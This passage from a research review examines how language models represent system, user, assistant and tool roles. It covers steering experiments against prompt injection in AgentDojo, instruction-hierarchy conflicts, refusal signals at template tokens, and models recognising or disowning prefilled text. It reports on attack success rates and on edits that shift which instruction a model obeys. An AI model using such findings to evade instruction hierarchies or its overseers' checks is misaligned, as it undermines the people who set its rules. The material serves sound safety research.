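Editing Qwen along the role direction at layer 20 worked no better than editing it along a random direction. In another set of AgentDojo runs, the role direction at that layer separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.727. A probe can therefore read the role signal, and the signal predicts behaviour, but changing it has almost no effect.

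The direction that did work came from the difference between runs in which the agent obeyed the injected command and runs in which it didn't. That difference could reflect anything that accompanies obedience, such as how prominent the command is or how close the model is to calling a tool. The direction's success shows that editing internal states can reduce obedience, but not that the edit worked by changing the perceived role.

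The location of the edit also mattered. In 96 runs on Qwen, attacks succeeded 84 per cent of the time without an edit, 83 per cent with an edit at a random token, 31 per cent with the same edit at the last token before the agent's action, and 28 per cent with it on the injected text itself. The result for the injected text fits the idea behind role confusion, that obedience depends partly on how the model represents the passage, although this direction was also derived from outcomes.

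Directions that worked on one source of text also transferred poorly to others. One estimated on simple tool results lowered the success rate of attacks through those results from 85 to 15 per cent, but hardly changed it for attacks through Slack or the agent's stored memory. A direction estimated on memory lowered the success rate of attacks through memory from 62 to 19 per cent and had little effect elsewhere. Probes could still distinguish instructions from data across sources. Removing the components that identified the source lowered their AUROC only from 0.972 to 0.958.

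If a model used one signal everywhere for "this is not an instruction", an edit learned from one source should help with the others. The poor transfer is evidence against a single signal, but it is not decisive. A direction estimated from tool results may mix a shared signal with features of those results. The effect of an edit can also depend on the surrounding text for reasons unrelated to roles. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), steering along the same direction can have opposite effects in an empty prompt and in a long conversation.

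### Steering between the system and the user

Two further attempts concern conflicts between system and user messages, which role markers are supposed to settle. The earlier one, *Who is In Charge?*, used 120,000 prompts. Its probes on Llama-3.1-8B predicted whether the reply would follow the system's instruction, the user's or neither. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.89, with most of the improvement across layers coming by about layer 10.

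The study also covered social conflicts, in which both instructions are in the user message but the text attributes them to people of different standing, such as a CEO and an intern. The probes for three kinds of social conflict had similar weights, but these weights had almost no similarity to those of the probes for system–user conflicts. *Who is In Charge?* therefore concludes that the model represents the two types of authority in different subspaces. This suggests that the model doesn't treat the system message as simply an instruction from someone of high standing.

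Low similarity between probes is limited evidence for separate subspaces, however, because different directions can carry much the same information. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, fitted three standard kinds of probe to the same conflicts on the same model. All of them predicted the winner well, but their directions had average cosine similarities of only 0.02 to 0.30, where 1 would mean identical directions. The case for separate subspaces is somewhat stronger than this comparison suggests, because the study behind it used one method throughout and its social probes did resemble one another. But system–user conflicts also put the instructions in two messages instead of one, which might account for part of the difference.

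*Who is In Charge?* then measured how much the tokens of each instruction raised or lowered the score of the reply's first token. The two instructions pushed the score in opposite directions in 25.6 per cent of system–user conflicts and 16.4 per cent of conflicts between a majority and a minority opinion. The paper treats this opposition as a sign that the model has detected the conflict. Its workshop abstract gives 17 per cent for system–user conflicts, so the size of the difference between the two kinds of conflict is uncertain. Opposition is also a loose measure of detection, since two instructions can raise the scores of different words without any part of the network comparing them.

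The study tested whether steering could make the model follow the system message as it follows social authority. It subtracted the average internal state for system–user conflicts from the average for majority–minority conflicts and added the difference to the model's states. The main test used one question, about the capital of China, with one role asking for fewer than five words and the other for more than 30. Stronger steering shortened the reply whichever role had asked for brevity. Adding random vectors of the same magnitude also had some effect, and the abstract reports that they increased compliance too.

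*Who is In Charge?* interprets this as a general boost to instruction following that ignores roles. But the test used a single question, and any reply that complies with one of these instructions violates the other, so the result could equally mean that steering shortens replies. Under either interpretation, the direction did not act as a signal of the system's authority. There was little reason to expect it to, since it was derived by comparing two kinds of conflict rather than by comparing roles.

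### A direction that favours the system message

Balp-Straffon and colleagues had more success with a benchmark of 41 pairs of conflicting requirements, such as bulleted versus numbered lists, where a program checks which one the reply meets. They measured how often eight models followed an instruction when it was in the system message and when it came first in a user message containing both instructions. Moving it to the system message raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and 20 for gpt-oss-20b. It lowered the rate by 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message in only 10 per cent of all conflicts.

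Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose this Llama model for their main probes and steering. A probe applied just before the reply predicted which side would win, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier that knew only the type of conflict, the phrasing style of each message and which requirement was in which role scored 0.80. They take the gap as evidence of an internal signal beyond these features of the prompt.

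The gap may be smaller than 17 points, because the comparison classifier adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it can't use combinations of them. Suppose that a model given conflicting instructions always writes plain English rather than JSON, a data format. It then follows the system message when that message specifies plain English, but not when it specifies JSON. Predicting this requires combining the conflict and arrangement features, and a classifier that could do so might come closer to 0.97.

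The researchers also found little evidence of a general signal for "the system wins". When they trained a probe on one category of conflict and tested it on another, it averaged 0.50 accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

For steering, they fitted a probe to each of four of the 41 conflicts and averaged the four directions. Adding this average at layer 12 raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system message from 13 to 53 per cent. Adding the direction that best separated the outcomes on the same conflicts gave only 16 per cent. So even among directions that predict the same thing, accuracy was a poor guide to which one would change behaviour.

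An average of 53 per cent hides a revealing pattern. When the system asked for plain English and the user for JSON, steering made the model follow the system in 85 per cent of replies. With the requirements exchanged, it hardly ever did. The conflict over past and present tense was equally lopsided, with 95 per cent in one arrangement and close to zero in the other. For these two conflicts, the edit seems to have pushed the model toward a certain kind of output, whoever had asked for it. (The program also counted some replies in the future tense as present tense.)

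In the conflicts over list style and the opening word, by contrast, steering produced more than 65 per cent compliance with the system message in both arrangements, which a preference for one kind of output can't explain. These results are the best evidence so far that editing an internal signal can shift authority from one message to another, but they come from two conflicts on one small model. The system message also always came first, so the steering direction might represent "follow the earlier instruction", and nobody has yet tried the edit with the order reversed.

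Researchers can also make a model follow the system's instruction over the user's without finding a role signal. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, edited the value vectors, which hold the information that attention passes on from each token. Their method finds the attention heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's to the first word of the reply. In those heads, it scales up the values of the system's instruction and scales down those of the user's. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, this raised compliance with the system's instruction from 6.8 to 83.5 per cent.

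The researchers have to specify which tokens belong to which instruction, so the model's own representation of roles doesn't affect which instruction the edit favours. Zeng and colleagues also applied the edit to instructions from people of different rank within a single user message, this time to weaken the senior person's instruction. Compliance with that instruction fell from 42 to 15 per cent, although both instructions had the user role. The edit changes how much influence a passage has, whether or not the model represents the speaker correctly.

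### Where reasoning models lose the hierarchy

These experiments intervene at one point in a process with several steps, any of which could fail. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) tried to locate the failing step using the reasoning that models write before they answer. They distinguish three kinds of failure: the model may overlook or misstate an instruction that applies, find the instructions but resolve the conflict wrongly, or resolve the conflict correctly but still write a reply that breaks the rule.

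They took conflicts from Zhang and colleagues' IHEval benchmark and put zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system instruction and the user's conflicting one. Another language model read the reasoning behind each wrong reply and attributed the failure to the earliest step that went wrong.

| Model | Rules about the form of the reply | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Few failures, increasingly from overlooked instructions | Very few failures |
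| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Wrong resolution in short contexts, overlooked instructions in long ones | Mostly wrong resolution |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Failures generally increased with length | Mostly a wrong reply after correct reasoning |

In one of the safety failures, the model's reasoning included the correct requirement that a protected code must not appear in the reply, but the reply included the code anyway. Clearer role markers would probably not have prevented this, because the requirement was already in the reasoning. Confusion about who is speaking is also an unlikely explanation for an instruction being overlooked after eight exchanges.

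Resolution failures bear most on role learning, but the category combines two errors. Kariyappa and Suh include cases where the model, in its reasoning, attributes an instruction to the wrong source or identifies the source correctly but ranks the sources wrongly. Ye and colleagues would call the first error a misperceived role and the second a failure to apply the hierarchy. Counting the two separately among Qwen's safety failures would show how often each occurs, to the extent that the written reasoning reflects it. Kariyappa and Suh treat that reasoning as evidence of the model's internal computation, not a complete record of it.

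A model can also fail to act on a conflict that it can detect. In a small test with Gemma-4-31B, the system prompt specified English only and the user later asked for French. Compliance with the system prompt fell from 62 per cent with one intervening exchange to zero with eight. When asked in a separate prompt whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, or whether the reply violated one, the same model was almost always right. It therefore had the information needed to spot the problem but did not use it until asked, though with so few instructions in the conversation, it could have answered from their content and order rather than their roles.

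### Decisions stored at the markers

Role markers can also affect behaviour in a way that doesn't depend on labelling a speaker. The markers between a user's message and the reply come after the whole request, have little content of their own, and are almost the same in every conversation. A model can therefore use its internal states at these tokens to collect information about the request and determine the response.

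In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They removed the template tokens that normally follow a harmful request and let the models continue. Llama-3's refusal rate fell from 96 to 59 per cent, Qwen2's from 98 to 81 and Llama-2's from 100 to 85. The markers before the request stayed in place, so the user's text still had the same label.

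They then compared internal states at the last token of the request and at the last template token after it. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted resembled other harmful requests, but at the last template token they resembled harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. So the state at the last token of the request mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, and the state at the last template token mostly reflected whether the model would refuse.

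Steering experiments supported the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues followed a request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The test works well because a single signal for both harm and refusal could not produce these opposite answers. None of the steering experiments on roles has a comparable test, in which a model that perceived a different speaker would reply differently from one that had only become more obedient.

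The refusal signal appears at the last template token, where the model predicts the first word of its reply, so that token's state has to reflect a coming refusal whatever kind of token it is. Removing the template also removes the cue that a reply should begin, which could lower the refusal rate by itself. An effect on later words would be stronger evidence that markers store information.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using a crosscoder. This tool describes the internal states of both models as sums of features from a shared list, which lets it identify features that matter only in the chat version. About 40 per cent of these chat-only features were active mainly on tokens from the chat template.

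To test whether this mattered for behaviour, they ran the upper half of the chat model on the base model's internal states and measured how far its predictions departed from those of the normal chat model. Adding the more chat-specific half of about 3,200 leading features at every token closed about half of this gap early in the reply. Restoring the chat model's own states at the template tokens alone worked as well or slightly better.

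Minder and colleagues left the first word of the reply out of the measurement, so the improvement must come from the effect of the states at the markers on later words. However, a substantial gap remained, and they looked at only one layer of a small model.

The markers here mostly store information other than roles. The chat-only features include ones for harmful requests, false statements by the user and the requested reply length, all of which concern the content of the message or the response to it. Information in these models passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the markers after a message can't label its words as user text.

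Changing or deleting markers therefore has two effects that are easy to confuse. It alters the information about who is speaking, and it disrupts the token positions where the model has learned to gather its conclusions. The second effect alone could explain why distilled models without boundary tokens become less safe, even if those models never represented who was speaking.

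## How models tell their own messages from other people's

Post-training treats the assistant role differently from the others. The loss usually counts only assistant text, and in use the model writes that text itself. If a model learns anything about who is speaking, one would therefore expect it to distinguish its own messages from everyone else's. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested this on 25 open-weight chat models from 14 developers. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested defences against prompt injection.)

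They define a self-index as a difference in internal states that distinguishes messages in the model's own role from the same text in other roles. Self-reference is the ability to use that difference to recognise a message as one's own. They borrow the distinction from biology. Nearly all animals process the signals they produce differently from external signals. A singing cricket, for example, suppresses its response to its own chirps. But most species fail to recognise themselves in a mirror.

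### One neutral text in three roles

The test uses 150 short descriptions, such as an account of three entries on a ledger page. They contain no instructions, role names or words like "I" or "you". Li and colleagues use each model's chat template to make three versions of each conversation, with the description in an assistant message, a user message or a system message. A user message follows with a question or a bare request for a response. The three versions differ only in the role word and any role-specific formatting that the template adds.

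Every model received the same descriptions, so "the model's own message" here means any message in the assistant role, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a deployed model's only record of what it wrote is the conversation it receives. The neutral wording also removes style as a cue, which outweighed the markers in Ye and colleagues' probes. The test can therefore show whether a role has an effect when no other cue competes with it, but not whether that effect persists when the style is misleading.

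To see whether the assistant version stands apart, the researchers compute a distance ratio at each layer:

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

D_US is the distance between the internal states for the same text as a user message and as a system message. D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the assistant version to those two. If the user and system versions lie close together and the assistant version lies far from both, R_A is small. R_U and R_S work the same way for the other two roles. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the ratios behave:

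| Invented case | D_US | D_AU | D_AS | R_A | R_U | R_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant version stands apart | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.36 | 1.25 | 1.71 |
| System version stands apart | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1.71 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| All three about equally far apart | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

A layer carries the self-index if R_A is the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80 per cent of the 75 held-out descriptions. The researchers measure the ratios on the message itself and at the last token before the reply, and a layer needs to meet the threshold in only one of these places. A model has a self-index if any layer beyond the first third of the network qualifies.

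The assistant is the role that stands apart in 13 of the 25 models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some pair of roles is always the closest, and the remaining role gets the smallest ratio however slight the difference. Even the last row of the table would count as a success. If the roles were arbitrary labels that each model separated in its own consistent way, the assistant would still stand apart in roughly a third of the models, or about eight.

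The results for individual models are more convincing. In Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant version was distinct from the other versions at all 64 layers, in every test description and with four distance measures. Three other models also showed the index at every layer when it was measured on the message itself.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the mark affects anything when nobody asks about authorship. They compared the model's predictions of each next token in the description under the three roles, using a divergence measure that is zero when two predictions are identical. In the median model that recognises its own messages, moving the text from the assistant role to either of the others changed the predictions at least five times as much as moving it between user and system. In the median model without an index, the predictions under the assistant role differed from those under one of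 the other roles by only about half as much as the user and system predictions differed from each other.

In theory, this ratio of divergences should be about 1/R_A² when the differences are small. Across the 25 models, the two quantities had a rank correlation of 0.94, although the fitted exponent was 1.57 instead of 2. Models with a larger gap in their last layer therefore changed their predictions more.

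The mark also lasts through the message. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others kept 99 per cent of its size from the first third of the message to the last. The difference between user and system kept 50 per cent, and the difference made by changing one ordinary word in an introductory sentence kept 39 per cent. To carry a role forward from a header, a model needs a signal that doesn't fade. However, these messages were only about 50 to 65 tokens long, and real ones can run to thousands.

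### From a mark to "I wrote this"

Li and colleagues asked each model whether it, the user or the system had written the previous message. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you", meaning the AI assistant, at least ten percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either user or system messages. Seven models met this threshold.

| Model | "You" for assistant messages | "You" for user or system messages, whichever is higher |
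|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 17% | 5% |

"Recognise" is a generous word for the last row, where the model claimed one assistant message in six.

All seven have a self-index. Six further models have the index and don't recognise their messages. GLM-4.6V-Flash, for instance, carried the index at all 40 of its layers, yet without reasoning it answered "you" for 55 per cent of assistant messages and 54 per cent of messages in one of the other roles. No model recognised its own messages without an index. If recognition and the index were unrelated, the chance of all seven recognisers falling among the 13 models with an index would be

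C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

This calculation treats the models as independent, but two of the seven are gpt-oss models and two are Qwen3.8 models. Models in the same family presumably share much of their training as well as their templates, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than P = 0.004 implies.

In this main test the assistant message opens the conversation, which rarely happens in ordinary chat, so the researchers also tested 17 models with a user's request for a short description placed first. Five recognised their own messages, and again all five had an index. Gemma-4-31B had not recognised its own messages in the main test and had no index there. With the request first, it recognised them and had an index at the last token before the reply in 40 of its 60 layers. Whether a model appears to recognise its own messages can therefore depend on whether they follow a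 user's request.

### Exchanging the mark

Li and colleagues next changed only the mark. At every layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differ most. They then replaced each state's values along these directions with the values from the same position in the same text under the other role. "Removal" gives an assistant message the user version's values, and "installation" does the reverse. This patch is better controlled than Yu and colleagues' exchange between weather and calculator requests, because the two runs differ in role but not in the request.

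The researchers tested the edits on six models, running one both with and without reasoning, for a total of seven configurations. The last two columns show how much of the original gap between assistant and user messages each edit closed. A figure above 100 per cent means the edit overshot.

| Configuration | "You", assistant message | "You", user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
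|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% |

Removal worked in every configuration, with none answering "you" for more than 7 per cent of its assistant messages afterwards. Installation worked less consistently. It made GLM-5.3-Flash claim only about three more user messages in every hundred, and using 64 directions per layer instead of eight raised GLM's figure to just 21 per cent of the gap. One possible reason is that the edits leave the role header unchanged, so the model can still read the original role there.

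Removal along eight random directions changed the answer by at most 15 percentage points, while removal along the fitted directions changed it by at least 17. These bounds are uncomfortably close, but the close cases come from MiMo and EXAONE, which had small gaps to begin with. In the Qwen and gpt-oss models, random directions had almost no effect. The edits also left comprehension intact. Every configuration was right at least 93 per cent of the time when asked for the last number in the message or the product of two unrelated numbers.

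Li and colleagues located the effect more precisely in the Qwen and gpt-oss models. These models' answers depended mostly on the mark at a message's closing tokens, and editing the final third of the network had little effect. This fits the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues and by Minder and colleagues that models gather conclusions about a message at the template tokens after it.

### A game that depends on who "I" is

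A model that answers "you" more often after an edit may only have become biased toward that answer. Li and colleagues therefore designed a number-guessing game in which the correct reply depends on who sent a message, but the model is never asked who sent it. The system message explains that a setter thinks of a number and a guesser tries to find it. The next message, such as "I'm the setter for this game", is placed in either the assistant role or the user role. The user then tells the model that it is its turn. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the announcement was its own and guess a number if it was the user's.

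To play correctly, the model has to work out whom "I" refers to, which is one thing a real representation of the speaker should help it do. Without edits, the models that passed a preliminary check always acted as setter when the announcement appeared under the assistant role and never when it appeared under the user role. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the edits changed the share of games in which the model acted as setter. The second version of the rules adds a sentence telling the model to answer questions that aren't moves in the game.

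| Configuration | Removal, first rules | Removal, second rules | Installation, first rules | Installation, second rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0 | 0 | +5 | +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | −41 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 | −36 | +56 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | not run | −100 | not run | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 | 0 | +52 | +66 |

Random directions moved these figures by two points at most. The results for gpt-oss-20b are the best evidence so far that an edit can change who a model takes the speaker to be. Using the same directions, the researchers shifted the reply one way by removing the mark and the opposite way by installing it, under both sets of rules and without asking the model who wrote the message. Greater obedience or a bias toward one kind of output wouldn't produce this pattern.

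The results are less consistent elsewhere. In five of the nine combinations of configuration and rules, one of the two edits had no effect, although Li and colleagues correctly point out that every change went in the predicted direction. After removal, Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning stopped saying that it had written the message but kept playing as the message's author. Its play must depend on something the eight directions do not capture, perhaps the header itself.

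MiMo and EXAONE never reached the editing stage because they acted as setter in at least 88 per cent of games, even when the user had claimed that role. They were also the two weakest at recognising their own messages, so any such ability they have doesn't seem to help them interpret "I". The first version for gpt-oss-120b dropped out because the model failed a control question about the rules.

### What the template contributes

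So far, "the role" has meant everything a template changes when a message moves into the assistant slot. Several templates change more than the role's name. Qwen3.8's template puts an empty reasoning block before an earlier assistant message to show that the model answered without writing out its thoughts. The gpt-oss template adds a tag for the final answer. User and system messages get neither, so a model could identify its own messages from this extra formatting and ignore the word "assistant".

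Li and colleagues tested this in three models. Qwen's template has an option that leaves out the empty block. For gpt-oss, they masked the two added tokens so later tokens couldn't attend to them, and renumbered the positions as if the tokens weren't there.

| Model | "You" with normal formatting | "You" with the added formatting removed or masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 79% | 10% |
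| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 96% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 94% |

The first row is the study's strongest evidence against the idea that models read the role itself. Although the header still contained the word "assistant" and the message was the same, recognition almost vanished, and by the study's criterion the model no longer had a self-index. The assistant version was now distinct on the message text at only nine of 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the network, and at none just before the reply.

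Qwen without reasoning evidently treats the block itself as the sign that a message is its own. The block also shifts the text by a few positions, but this doesn't explain its effect, because the rate of "you" stayed at 79 per cent when the researchers kept the block and renumbered the tokens to match the user version.

The model's errors are partly understandable if every non-reasoning reply in its training had an empty block, because a reply without one would then look malformed, and a model can't be expected to understand a format it hasn't learned. But this explanation still implies that the role word alone has very little effect in this mode. When the block is missing, Qwen does much better with reasoning on, perhaps because it can then work out the answer from the header.

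The two gpt-oss models, by contrast, seem to get most of the information from the ordinary role header. Masking the added tokens lowered the result by 16 points for the smaller model and three for the larger one. With those tokens masked, exchanging the eight directions still removed the claim completely, from 61 and 94 per cent to zero.

Installing the mark makes a model claim a user message as its own, even though the message has no template formatting. This shows that the model's answer depends on an internal signal, but not where that signal came from. Li and colleagues argue from this result that template formatting can't explain their findings in general. But the installed values come from a run in which the formatting was present, so they may encode "an empty reasoning block came before this text".

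A comparison that Li and colleagues don't make strengthens the suspicion. According to their list of templates, all seven models that recognise their own messages in the main test have formatting before an earlier assistant message. Most of the twelve models without an index have no added formatting. Exceptions include ERNIE, which wraps assistant text in tags but shows no index. Conversely, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have an index without added formatting, but neither recognises its own messages.

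Gemma-4-31B recognised its own messages when they followed a user's request, even though its template adds nothing to assistant messages. So recognition doesn't require extra formatting, although most of the models tested so far that recognised their own messages did have it.

### Why twelve models show no index

A model without a self-index may still register roles. The test checks only whether the assistant role stands apart from the other two. A model that separates all three roles equally well may fail it, and so will one in which the system role stands apart. The second case wouldn't be surprising, because Ye and colleagues found that the system role is closely tied to the start of the text. If the threshold were 70 per cent instead of 80, Gemma-4-31B, OLMo-2-13B and Moonlight-16B-A3B would also have an index in the main test.

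General ability doesn't explain well which models have the index or recognise their own messages. Models with more total parameters are somewhat more likely to do both, with a rank correlation of 0.42, but scores on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, show no relation to either. Two models with nine billion parameters have the index at every layer, while five models with 27 to 36 billion lack it entirely. Reasoning doesn't make up for a missing index. Eight of the models without one can reason before answering, and none of them recognised more than 8 per cent of its own messages.

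Li and colleagues conjecture that the index forms when training rewards a model for telling its own text from text that comes from outside. One example would be reinforcement learning on agent tasks, where the model has to keep its own records apart from tool results and user input. Their evidence is that Qwen3.8-27B has an index, while Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which share its architecture, do not. They haven't tested the conjecture, which they say would require comparing checkpoints from before and after such training.

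However, the three Qwen models also use different templates, and only Qwen3.8's adds the empty reasoning block. Without that block and with reasoning off, Qwen3.8's assistant version is distinct from the other versions on the message text at nine layers, compared with six for Qwen3.6 and 13 for Qwen3.5. With reasoning off, the template could therefore explain the whole difference between the generations.

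Training may explain more of the difference between models in reasoning mode, where Qwen3.8 identifies 63 per cent of its messages as its own even without the block, compared with 0 and 2 per cent for the older models. This comparison is also imperfect, because Qwen3.8's template opens reasoning conversations with a system message about effort, which the older templates lack. Still, something besides the block must have changed, and agent training is a reasonable candidate.

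### Recognising text by who wrote it

In all these tests the assistant slot held text that the model had not written. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, asked about actual authorship. Instead of questioning the model, they measured how uncertain it was about each next token as it read a passage:

H = − Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability the model gives to token v. This quantity, the entropy, is near zero when the model gives almost all the probability to one token.

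In one experiment, five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and each then read all the answers. Every model's uncertainty was lowest when it read its own. In Llama-3.1-70B, this held whether the answers appeared in an assistant message, in a user message or without a chat template. Putting the answers in an assistant message lowered uncertainty further, so authorship and role each had an effect. The reduction in uncertainty for a model's own text was absent in models of about two billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

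Ai2 released a checkpoint of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, after each stage of training, which made it possible to see when the effect arises. The stages after pretraining were supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table compares the model's uncertainty on its own text with its average uncertainty on other models' text.

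| Checkpoint | In an assistant message | In a user message | Without a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower on own text | Higher on own text | Higher on own text |
| Preference optimisation | Lower on own text | Lower on own text | Lower on own text |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower, slightly wider gap | Lower, wider gap | Lower, wider gap |

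After supervised fine-tuning, the model's own text made it more certain only where the chat template marked that text as its own. Preference optimisation removed this dependence on the template. From that stage on, the model's own text made it more certain even under a user marker, where a strict reading of roles would treat the text as someone else's.

A model can also recognize its own messages by how familiar the text is, and this cue can conflict with the role marker. If a user pastes an earlier reply back into the chat, for example, the text is familiar as the assistant's but carries a user marker. Ye and colleagues saw something similar when assistant answers placed inside tool markers kept their high assistant scores.

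Asvin G. and Lindsey call the effect implicit recognition, but it may only reflect how predictable the text is, which a model can track without representing an author. A model's own text consists of tokens to which it assigned high probability, and the researchers found that unsurprising input lowers the model's uncertainty about what follows. When they steered the internal signal for surprise, the uncertainty changed in the expected direction. Even a pretrained Llama grew more certain as it continued text made of its own most likely words.

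Familiarity doesn't fully explain the result either. Llama's uncertainty fell inside the chat format even when the next token was exactly as surprising as the model had predicted, but it did not fall outside the format. Llama was also more certain when the system prompt gave it the same persona that had produced the text, such as a pirate, and most certain when both personas were its default assistant.

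It is also unclear how far the history of OLMo-3 applies to other models, since OLMo-3 is one family and the questions were simple, such as how to make good coffee. Still, its history shows that a response specific to the assistant slot can appear after supervised fine-tuning, without agent training. If Li and colleagues' index develops in a similar way, agent training might strengthen it but not be necessary for it.

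### Words that the model did not choose

Prefilling, which means writing part of the assistant's reply for the model, is another way to separate the slot from authorship. The words appear under the assistant's marker, but the model didn't choose them. Lindsey (2026) used prefilling with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident.

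The models usually said that the false answer was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern for "bread" to the model's internal states while it read the sentence, before the false answer. The model now often accepted "bread" as its intended reply, and sometimes invented a reason for it. To check whether interference alone could explain the change, Lindsey also tried adding a pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the "bread" pattern after the false answer didn't have a similar effect.

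The role marker can't explain why the model disowned "bread" in one case and accepted it in another, because the word was in the assistant slot in every condition. The answer depended on whether the word matched something the model had represented before the reply began, which is why the timing matters. In that respect the model checks a message against an earlier intention, which is closer to what people mean by authorship than responding to a label is.

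Lindsey tested 50 sentence-word pairs and found that the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. He stresses that such abilities are "highly unreliable", and that adding patterns to a model's internal states creates a situation that never occurs in normal use. The effect also peaked at a different layer from the other kinds of introspection he tested, so it probably isn't part of one general ability to introspect.

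Asvin G. and Lindsey found a comparable mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B. In one test, they asked the model to think of a food and began its answer with a sentence about haggis. When told that the opening might not be its own, the model could often report that it had been inserted. They then replaced the model's stored information about the user's request with the corresponding information from a request to describe haggis. For all five subjects they tested, the model mostly stopped reporting an insertion, even though the answer was the same.

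The replacement worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. It also worked without the part of the change that carried surprise and uncertainty. So the verdict doesn't depend on the signal that makes a model more certain about its own text. A model can have one kind of recognition without the other, and both are different from reading the assistant marker.

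Newer models can sometimes detect such insertions without help from the researchers' edits. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models choices on which they had stable preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and inserted assistant text that argued for the option they did not prefer. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on their form, and never disowned text it had produced. With more explicit prompting, it identified up to 95 per cent of one kind of insertion.

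Models also often drifted back to their usual preference without saying that anything was wrong. Across models, how often this happened was almost uncorrelated with how accurately they identified the insertions. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model called the text foreign, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether it returned to its usual preference. Asking only a yes-or-no question about authorship would have missed much of this.

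Formatting also affected judgments of authorship in longer agent transcripts, where the evaluation software had left hidden tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for saying it hadn't written the messages, and removing the tags changed its answers substantially. Some of its apparent knowledge of authorship therefore came from knowing what an assistant message normally looks like, as with Qwen and its empty reasoning block.

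The models also mixed up authorship with credit. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a programming transcript if the attempt had succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful ones. Outside the assistant slot, models can fail almost entirely to recognize their own messages. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes pilot work in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged at most 7 and 14 per cent, respectively, of their own German chat messages to be AI-written. The models had written those messages to pass as human, but simple probes of open-weight models could still distinguish them from human messages, so the information needed to recognize them was available.

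## Assistant preferences in predictions of the user's words

Post-training teaches a chat model to refuse some tasks and help with others, usually with a loss that covers only the assistant's messages. A model that has learned that the user is a different speaker should therefore not apply the assistant's preferences when it predicts the user's words. Researchers can test this by cutting a user message short and measuring which word the model predicts next.

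### A coin that favours the harmless task

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a test of this kind on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the text, a person tells the model that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks it should do. In one example, heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a script to help poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the person reports the result.

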